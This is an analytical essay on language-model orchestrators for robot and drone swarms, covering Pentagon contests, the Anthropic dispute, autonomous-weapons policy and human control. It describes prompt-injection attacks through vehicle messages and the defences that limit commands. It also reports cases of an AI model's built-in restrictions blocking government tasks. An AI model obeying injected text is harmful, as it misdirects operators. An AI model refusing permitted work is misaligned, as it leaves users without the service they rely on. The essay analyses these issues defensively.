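Kawabe and Takano (2026) measure the gain most clearly, in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*. Their benchmark has 70 household tasks for teams of two to four simulated robots. GPT-4o, an older language model, turns each order into a formal problem, and a conventional planner tries to solve it. If the planner fails, the language model receives the reason, revises its instructions and tries again.

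In one task, the robots had to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first plan failed because the fridge was closed, so the language model added a step in which a second robot opened it. The next plan failed because the second robot was blocking the way. The plan worked after another revision added a step in which that robot moved aside.

The full system succeeded on 95% of tasks with a few separate parts, 84% of tasks with many dependent steps and 60% of tasks with vague orders. When GPT-4o planned directly, without a conventional planner, it succeeded on 32%, 0% and 0%. Vague orders were the hardest even with checking, because a planner can check that a plan is possible but not that it matches what the person meant.

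Without the revisions, overall success fell from 84% to 47%. The revisions also raised average planning time from 32 to 173 seconds. A wait of nearly three minutes is acceptable before a long coastal search but far too long when a boat is drifting towards rocks. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) reports a similar benefit for construction robots, whose plans stopped failing during execution once the software checked them in stages and retried the faulty parts.

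Checking works well partly because code can easily find many errors. Tuzov and colleagues tested language models on 44 kinds of order. When answers did not have to fit a fixed template, the local models, which ran on the team's own computer, passed between 70.0% and 87.3% of the time, and the best data-centre model passed 93.2%. With a template, the data-centre model scored 95.0%, but one local model fell from 87.3% to 19.1%. Of the local models' 259 failures without a template, 34 were unreadable as structured data, 81 had a faulty plan structure, 82 involved the details of formations, and only one had the wrong robot identifiers.

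Passing a test did not always show that a plan was correct. One test checked which robots the plan named and how many destinations it had, but not whether the destinations were the ones requested. The same team also had a rule that removed a second robot from a pickup that needed only one. All 18 simulated missions in their main series succeeded, but two were repeats that replaced incomplete runs after a software change, so the series does not give a success rate.

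### How small errors add up

Suppose the software misreads 2% of orders (an invented figure) and the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting 50 orders right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one mistake. If the readback catches nine out of ten misreadings, the rate of undetected mistakes falls to 0.2% and the chance of at least one in 50 orders to about 10%.

In practice, mistakes are often not independent. When Tuzov and colleagues tested models without a template, two small ones had almost the same pass rate but failed in different ways. Gemma 3 12B passed 71.4% of its attempts, succeeding nearly every time on 32 of the 44 kinds of order and failing every time on the other 12. Qwen 3.5-4B passed 70.0% but succeeded at least once on 41 kinds.

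Retrying would often fix Qwen's occasional failures, if a check detected them, but not Gemma's consistent ones. However, engineers can find a consistent failure in testing and warn operators about it, while an occasional one may first appear in the field.

### Inserted instructions

A language model that reads messages, documents or signs in camera images may treat text in them as an order, a problem called prompt injection. For example, a false status message from a vehicle might contain an order to end the search. The model cannot reliably separate the operator's words from everything else it reads.

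The main safeguard is to limit what any order from the model can do. Ramos Silva and Burke describe another team's test on small electronic devices, in which the standard check on the format of commands stopped only 1% of injection attempts. A stricter system that specified the permitted functions and range of values stopped 78%. It also stopped all 138 attempts to use functions that were not permitted, none of which the standard check caught.

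The remaining 22% show the limit of this approach. "Return to base" is a permitted command with permitted values, so code that examines only the command cannot detect that a stranger wrote it. Requiring the operator's approval helps but causes more interruptions. Some tests also include few dangerous requests. In *PEACE* (2026), a preliminary trial of a drone-flying agent, only 8 of the 108 prompts concerned safety violations.

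### Scout AI's Fury

Fury, the military orchestrator from the first section, follows many of the same steps. In a February press release, its maker, Scout AI (2026), describes a demonstration in California with one ground vehicle and several drones. According to the release, Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, and monitored the vehicles' video and position data during the mission. NextGenDefense adds that after the mission, Fury writes a report for commanders to review.

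Fury relies on AI more heavily than most of the research designs. Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, says it uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a written instruction and produces actions directly. Scout AI says that Fury also reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes commands in the vehicle's own format, without changing the vehicle's software. If this works reliably, it would remove much of the engineering that made Replicator's mixed fleet so difficult. But a language model could invent a command or mix up units during translation, sending a vehicle to the wrong place. Fixed code could check each command against the maker's specification, but the release does not mention such a check.

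The release also says that Fury gives the vehicles their tasks in natural language. If each vehicle has to interpret its task, an order to three vehicles involves four interpretations, one by the orchestrator and one by each vehicle. At the invented 2% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in an order rises to about 8%.

Scout AI says that the demonstration used real hardware without scripted control. One filmed success shows that the approach can work, but the company does not report how many attempts it made, how many plans failed or how often people corrected the system, so Fury cannot be compared with the systems that Iannoli and colleagues tested. Some defence officials wanted generative AI only to translate orders, but Fury also makes the plan and revises it during the mission.

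## The AI companies in the contest, February to April 2026

The Pentagon did not announce who had entered the AVO Challenge. Almost everything public about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters relied on unnamed sources and on documents they had seen. The companies confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported.

| Company | Reported part in the contest | What the company confirmed |
|---|---|---|
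| OpenAI | AI partner in two successful bids, one led by Applied Intuition | Two partners' bids include its open-source technology |
| SpaceX and xAI | Successful joint bid for the whole project | Nothing (neither replied) |
| Palantir | Among the companies picked | No statement reported |
| Google | Successful bid, withdrawn on 11 February | It reviewed the project and chose not to pursue it |
| Anthropic | Unsuccessful bid | Nothing (it declined to comment) |

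The big AI developers already had close ties to the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) covers records The Intercept sued to obtain about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and xAI

OpenAI's involvement was the first to become public. On 13 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had selected two defence companies that were working with OpenAI. Two unnamed people said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting.

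Manson soon added that Applied Intuition, a maker of autonomous vehicles, led one of the two bids. Bloomberg had seen that submission, which limits OpenAI to an element called "mission control", so in this case the evidence for the limit includes a document as well as people's accounts. Bloomberg did not name the other partner, which could be Palantir, though Palantir could also have entered separately.

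OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the two bids included the company's "open-source technology" and that any use would have to follow its usage policy. The technology is presumably the models that OpenAI lets anyone download and run on their own computers. Such models would suit DIU, which hopes for software that can work without a remote data centre. But OpenAI cannot monitor what a partner does with a downloaded model, or switch it off. Whether the model is used only for translation would then depend on how Applied Intuition builds the rest of the system.

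SpaceX and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, had announced a merger earlier in February. Manson's sources expected them to work on the entire project together. She reports no limits on their role like those in Applied Intuition's bid. At the time, xAI was advertising for engineers with security clearances and promising to complete the hiring process within a week.

Musk signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and he has argued for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack their own targets beyond meaningful human control. The contest's published terms leave open who would choose the targets, so his companies may have to settle that in their own design. Entering the contest therefore does not necessarily contradict his position.

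### Google's withdrawal and its April agreement

Google had already left the contest when these reports appeared, but the public did not learn of it until 28 April. According to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of Bloomberg's story, Google's proposal was among the successful ones. On 11 February, 17 days after applications closed, the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg saw records in which Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The records also mentioned an internal ethics review before the decision. Some employees who had worked on the project were disappointed.

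A spokesperson for Google Public Sector said the company had reviewed the project and "decided not to pursue a bid" so it could concentrate on work where its models were most effective. That seems to conflict with Bloomberg's sources, who said Google's bid had succeeded. The spokesperson did not address the ethics review.

Both reasons may be true. Google was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, so a shortage of resources is hard to take literally. More likely, Google preferred to use its engineers elsewhere. The ethics review may have been why, but Bloomberg does not report what the review concluded.

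Google continued to do military work. On 27 April, more than 580 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed an agreement for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software use Google's models.

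The agreement allows the models to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reports that it also says they "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but does not define that phrase. The government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. The article's headline places the agreement and the withdrawal on the same day, but they were almost eleven weeks apart.

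The Next Web says Google distinguishes between selling general-purpose models and building a particular weapon, and doubts that the distinction means much on a classified network. The employees had made a similar point in their letter, arguing that Google could guarantee it had no part in such harms only by refusing all classified work. They are right that Google cannot see how people use its models on an isolated military network. The distinction still matters somewhat, because somebody has to build an orchestrator and Google declined to. But another company could build one on Google's models.

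### Anthropic's bid

Anthropic also applied, and the Pentagon turned it down. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* carries a March Bloomberg report whose sources are all unnamed. They said Anthropic had proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinate a fleet of drones. Claude would have had no role in autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted a joint research program with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. Bloomberg could not find out why the bid failed.

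This role was larger than the one reported for OpenAI, because coordinating a fleet includes deciding which vehicle does what. Anthropic publicly opposed the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, but one person said the company did not consider the project such a use. A human would still be able to monitor the system and stop it.

That is a fairly permissive reading of the line. A person who can stop a system has less control than one who must approve each action, especially when the system acts quickly. The bid is also strong evidence that Anthropic was willing to help build military drones, even during a dispute with the Pentagon about the company's limits.

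### The dispute over limits on use

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add it to GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This history comes from Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on part of the dispute.

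Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

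The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael, the under secretary who had run DIU when the contest opened, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

If that account is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander may not have time for a phone call during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a more general case for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

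Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified cloud systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal required "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Altman's phrase gives this criticism some support, since a commander can be responsible for an attack without approving it in advance.

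#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws. In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

Lin found no support for the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

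The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the label on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail, according to the opinion quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users.

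Lin's findings about access do not resolve this worry, because a model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse one during an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The Pentagon tests each model before use, but it cannot test every order somebody might give.

However, other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. The one case of refusals that Lin describes involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, not Anthropic's separate version for national security work. The danger of refusals is therefore a better reason to test any orchestrator for them than to exclude one supplier. The majority left that judgement to the president and the secretary.

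#### The position in December 2026

The label upheld in Washington still kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's systems in late 2026. In September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request a week later. They warned that the ruling would let the current and later administrations punish any company that fell out of favour, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026).

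The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would reopen the question without settling it.

The label also affects the companies that did get into the contest. Anthropic says in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Even on that narrow reading, a company could not sell the Pentagon an orchestrator built on Claude while the label remains in place.

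### When translation becomes a decision

OpenAI's reported limit, Anthropic's bid and the worries of some defence officials all depend on a distinction between translating an order and controlling a weapon. One way to tell which the software is doing is to give the same order and written rules to two careful people. If both would fill in the same command, software that fills it in is translating. If they could reasonably differ, the order leaves a choice open, and whoever or whatever makes that choice is making part of the decision.

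Even a very short order can fail this test. Bloomberg's example of a spoken command is "left". The order doesn't include a distance, and if a drone is flying towards the operator, her left is its right. The model has to guess the direction and distance unless a written rule sets them, for instance that "left" always means 50 metres to the left of the direction of travel.

Guesses matter most when an action cannot be undone. Suppose one of the rescue worker's drones carries an inflatable raft, which it can drop only once. She says, "Help the kayaker by the rocks," but the camera shows two people in the water. When the model turns her words into valid commands and releases the raft, it also chooses which person gets it.

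The software could prevent this by asking her which person she means whenever more than one fits the description. It could also bar the language model from issuing the release command, so that only a separate button under her control drops the raft. The second measure is stronger because it works even when the model is confident and wrong. The same separation would keep a language model used as a translator from affecting the release of a weapon, provided that its output does not also determine what the person at the button sees.

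An orchestrator also turns the vehicles' reports into words for the operator. If a camera detects a possible swimmer with 40% confidence but the model's summary is "nobody found", she will probably send the drone elsewhere. Although she makes the decision, the model's output determines which facts she bases it on. She needs access to the original picture and the confidence score, and fixed code should determine which detections she must see.

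A model that only translates orders needs to run only when somebody gives one. If the software calls the model again because a boat has broken down or a new object has appeared, there is no new order to translate, and the model is choosing what to do next. Under Applied Intuition's bid, other software would make those choices. Anthropic's plan to coordinate the fleet may well have had the model make them.

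The rule for what vehicles do when the operator doesn't respond can undo all these precautions. Suppose 60 vehicles each receive a new task every five minutes, or one every 5 seconds overall, and the operator needs 10 seconds to check each task. She can check at most half of them. If vehicles wait for her approval, a queue builds up. If they proceed unless she objects, at least half the tasks start unchecked, although she could in theory have stopped any of them. The human ability to "monitor and stop" in Anthropic's bid therefore depends on the number of vehicles and the pace of the tasks.

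The command to stop should not pass through the language model. A button that sends every vehicle a fixed signal would still work if the model misinterpreted the operator, refused the order or crashed. It would also reduce the danger that worried the appeals court, though losing the model would still leave the operator with slower controls.

A company that only supplies the model controls none of this. Google cannot see how the military uses its models on classified networks, Anthropic could not enforce its own restrictions, and OpenAI apparently supplied models that run without its involvement. The company that builds the orchestrator decides which commands the model can issue, and the Pentagon decides whether to accept that design. A promise to "only translate" covers only one component. In the later phases, other parts of the same system could find targets and act on them, within the limits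 of official weapons policy.

### The case for giving the model more to do

The defence officials who wanted to confine generative AI to translation were worried about a well-known weakness: language models sometimes present false statements as reliable. Manson names this among the reasons for concern. Lin also treated it as undisputed that a model is more likely to depart from what people intend when it acts on its own with little supervision, which adds to the concern.

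There are also arguments against limiting the AI to strict translation. A strict translator has to ask more questions, and with a 5-second question for every order, one person could direct about four drones instead of the six in the earlier fan-out example. The Pentagon's AI strategy also calls for a larger role, with AI agents used in battle for work ranging from planning campaigns to targeting.

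A language model may also cope better than conventional code with events that no programmer foresaw. If the drones lost their link to the rescue worker and then found a fallen power line across their route, conventional code might have only a general rule to follow, such as flying home. A model that knows the purpose of the search could continue on the seaward side and report later. There is a similar case for Anthropic's proposal for joint research, because nobody will learn how reliable such models are without testing them in controlled conditions.

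These arguments are strongest for choices that someone can reverse, such as a route or the order in which drones search. Conventional planners already handle many of those choices well, so limiting the model to translation would do little harm in routine operations, but more when something unexpected happens. The arguments are much weaker for an irreversible choice like dropping the only raft. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the operator would still need to know that two people were in the water before the raft went to one of them.

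## Human control over weapons: the rules and the dispute

US policy allows weapons that choose their own targets and does not require a person to approve every attack. It requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before troops get them, but leaves much to those officials' judgement. How strictly the policy would apply to an orchestrator depends on whether the vehicles are armed and who picks the targets.

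### Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. The revised text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.
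- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. A weapon sent against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

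When the original policy came out, the research group FAS quoted a definition from it that used the words "human operator", where the 2023 text has only "operator". Dropping "human" makes no difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not formally define this phrase. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. That is reasonable, because a ship under missile attack has less time to decide than a patrol with an hour to plan. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the rule.

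#### Reviews, tests and exceptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it goes into service. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or ask the operator.

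The under secretary for research and engineering is one of the three officials who review systems at the development stage. Emil Michael held that post when he opened the AVO Challenge as DIU's acting director, so he might review software from his own contest.

The testing rules cover both kinds of weapon however the Pentagon buys them, including through a prize contest. Testers have to use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Later changes to the software need testing too.

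The 2023 text exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming a radio

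The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Stephen Feinberg, who held the post in 2026, also oversees DRPM-UxS. The testing rules and the human judgment standard still apply under a waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. LawAI lists this provision among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

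Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". Another Breaking Defense article reported that some experts liked the revision for its new flowchart and for a working group that helps weapon developers through the approval process. Human Rights Watch (2023) found it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic warned that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Supporters and critics were largely describing the same feature, a clear route to approval, which helps anyone who wants to build such a weapon.

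The public cannot judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was applying the new version, and the Pentagon has published little about specific weapons since.

### Which uses of an orchestrator the directive covers

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it would not cover the rescue worker's coastal search even if the drones carried out the whole search autonomously.

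| Use of the orchestrator | Treatment under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Unarmed vehicles search, scout or carry supplies | Outside the directive |
| Armed vehicles attack only what an operator has selected | Design and testing rules, no senior review |
| Supervised vehicles defend a base or an unmanned boat against incoming objects | Design and testing rules, no senior review |
| Software selects and attacks other targets, including people | Design and testing rules, plus senior review before development and before service |

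The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles could matter a great deal to a program like AVO. Unlike the exemption for bases, it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks, so a commander could describe much of what an armed fleet does as protecting its own boats.

Reconnaissance is a clear case only while the scouting drones work alone. If an orchestrator passes sightings from unarmed drones to armed vehicles, those sightings help determine what the vehicles attack. The directive does not mention orchestrators, and it takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary. Tan sees a general problem in that the policy is about individual weapon systems, while autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms.

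An orchestrator that works with any maker's vehicles would also keep changing. An autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. One new type of boat might not be a substantial difference, but ten new types and a year of software updates probably would be, so someone has to keep track of the combined changes.

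Outside the largest programs, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, a standard step in procurement. The contest is run in sprints and may have no such review, so it is also unclear when the first approval would be due. Tests and experiments do not count as putting a weapon into service, so companies could finish all five phases before needing the final approval.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

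On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to the rules.

The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The 2023 text arguably needs an update because it predates AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Tan opposes a complete overhaul but wants the Pentagon to say where such agents belong.

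In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, asked Hegseth what would protect troops and civilians if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. That could give an enemy a motive to cause an accident by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. He also asked whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

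The definition of a specific target group may matter more for an orchestrator than anything else in the rewrite. Tan gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but the current text leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If the Pentagon decides that they may, software will be able to do much of the searching and choosing of targets under the "semi-autonomous" label, which exempts it from senior review.

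### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

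The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, three days before the Pentagon's statement on AVO. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, had expected states to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign group that published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, released that count halfway through the week. Pakistan told the conference that the decision on the proposal would determine the convention's credibility.

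*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday it proposed to "negotiate" an "instrument" that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Work will continue until 2028, and the CCW's expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

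Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. There is less evidence about the United States. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, writes that both countries had gradually weakened the text, but the specific objections he reports from the final hours are all Russian. An earlier draft would mainly have clarified existing law and added new rules only "where necessary". That would have suited the United States, whose directive relies on existing law and internal review.

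China's position is harder to establish. In 2023 the Harvard clinic listed China among the countries that had consistently resisted a binding treaty, along with the United States, Russia, India, Israel, Britain and others. Løvold mentions no Chinese objection in 2026. China may have softened its position, or it may have left the objections to Russia.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflict, wants binding rules. In August, it set out elements for a treaty (ICRC, 2026). During the conference, it urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control". Four days after the conference was due to end, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric took the issue to the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026) said in *ICRC president* that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

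Part of the dispute is about wording. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, reports that 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Tan finds the American and the ICRC wording equally ambiguous. But "meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon has to meet, while "appropriate" leaves room to decide that very little human involvement is enough.

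Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one outside the CCW. They could probably agree on stronger rules that way, but a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States and Russia would have little reason to join.

### Does an orchestrator keep people in control?

Much of the case for an orchestrator comes from comparing it with using a separate pilot for each drone. A commander with 20 armed drones would then need 20 pilots, each of whom has to hear an order correctly, remember its limits and apply them under stress. With an orchestrator, the commander states a boundary once, in ordinary language, and fixed code can apply it to every vehicle. A log records what happened, and one person can stop the whole fleet. DIU also wants companies to work alongside military operators, who could point out confusing displays early.

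Critics can answer that 20 pilots are also 20 people who might notice that something is wrong. If each of the rescue worker's drones had its own pilot, a pilot might see a swimmer below and delay landing, even though nobody had told her to look for swimmers. An orchestrator removes those pilots. The commander still approves the overall plan, but she may not understand how the software turned her sentence into 20 routes, and people used to good plans tend to check them less carefully.

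Supporters reasonably reply that pilots get tired and each sees through only one camera, while software can monitor all 20 and alert the commander. But the software will raise an alert only about things it can recognise, while a pilot can react to something nobody had planned for.

The argument about lost links is harder for the supporters to answer. A stop button works only on vehicles that can receive its signal. Designers can give each vehicle its own limits and have its permission to act expire after, say, five minutes without contact, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 kilometres in that time. A shorter period is safer but makes jamming more effective, because an enemy can halt the whole fleet by cutting the link for less time. Commanders whose fleets are repeatedly halted this way will want a longer period.

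Limits stored on board preserve a real form of control because they restrict where and when the vehicle may act, even when nobody can reach it. However, the vehicle cannot detect from these limits that the reason for acting has disappeared.

### Twenty requests in one minute

Suppose the rescue worker now has 20 drones, each carrying one raft, and a ferry has capsized. Within 60 seconds, every drone reports a possible swimmer and requests permission to release its raft.

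She has 60 ÷ 20 = 3 seconds for each request. If moving her eyes to the next picture and pressing a button takes 1 second, she has 2 seconds left to decide whether the picture shows a person, a seal or a floating jacket.

If she needs 10 seconds to judge each request properly, she can deal with 6 in the minute, and the other 14 have to wait. She finishes the last one after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which is a long time for someone in cold water.

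The software could combine requests that seem to concern the same swimmer. If it combines 12 of the 20 requests into one, she has 9 decisions to make and nearly 7 seconds for each. But the software then determines that the 12 pictures show one person, and if they show two, one swimmer may not get a raft.

### Approving a plan in advance

She could instead spend ten minutes before launch setting conditions. The drones may release rafts without her approval if they are inside a marked area, it is before dark, no boat is within 50 metres and the software's confidence that it has found a person is at least 90%. They may drop no more than 15 rafts in total, and she decides every other case.

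If 15 of the 20 requests meet the conditions, she has 12 seconds for each of the remaining 5. That is more than the 10 she needs, and she gives most of her attention to the difficult cases.

In return, she gives up seeing the other 15 cases. She has approved a rule, and the software checks whether each case meets it. If its confidence scores are accurate and each case scores exactly 90%, an average of 1.5 of the 15 rafts will go to something other than a person. She accepted that when she approved the plan, even if she didn't work out the number. A badly chosen condition can waste all 15 rafts, whereas a mistaken button press wastes only one, so the cap on the total is one of the most valuable parts of the plan.

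The plan also goes out of date. A swimmer drifting at half a metre per second moves 600 metres in 20 minutes and may leave the marked area. Conditions that expire quickly reduce this problem, but the operator must spend time on each renewal.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review if an operator approves each target, because the operator has then selected it. If a plan authorises attacks on any target of a certain type within an area, the weapon is autonomous and needs two senior reviews. The time spent on the decision doesn't change this, even if the operator had only 3 seconds to approve a target or a commander spent hours on the plan's limits.

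This is reasonable, because software that chooses targets can make mistakes that a person pressing a button might catch. But it gives designers an incentive to keep a human in the process, even a hurried one. The Pentagon requires displays that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and 3 seconds would often be too short for that. A limit on requests per minute, set from trials with real operators, would make the requirement much easier to enforce. The limit could apply to armed vehicles however the operator gives approval.

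### Who answers for an error

The existing law of armed conflict applies to any attack that an orchestrator helps carry out. It places duties on people and states, not on software. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and call off an attack if they learn that the target is wrong. Someone has to be able to learn that, which is difficult once the drones have lost their link to the operator and are carrying out the plan.

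If an orchestrated attack hits a civilian boat because the software mistook it for the one an operator had marked, the state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. It is responsible for its armed forces' conduct whether the fault was in the order, the software or the radio, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual first.

Individual guilt is much harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an operator who honestly believed that the software had identified the right boat has probably not committed one. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits badly here because software cannot commit a crime. In the case of the scattered tanks, Tan considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would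 be responsible for what the drones did next.

A commander is also responsible for her own orders. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. This includes a commander who approves a plan but never sees the individual requests. Failing to take such care can lead to military discipline even when it is not a crime. The liability of the company that wrote the faulty software depends mostly on its contract and on national law.

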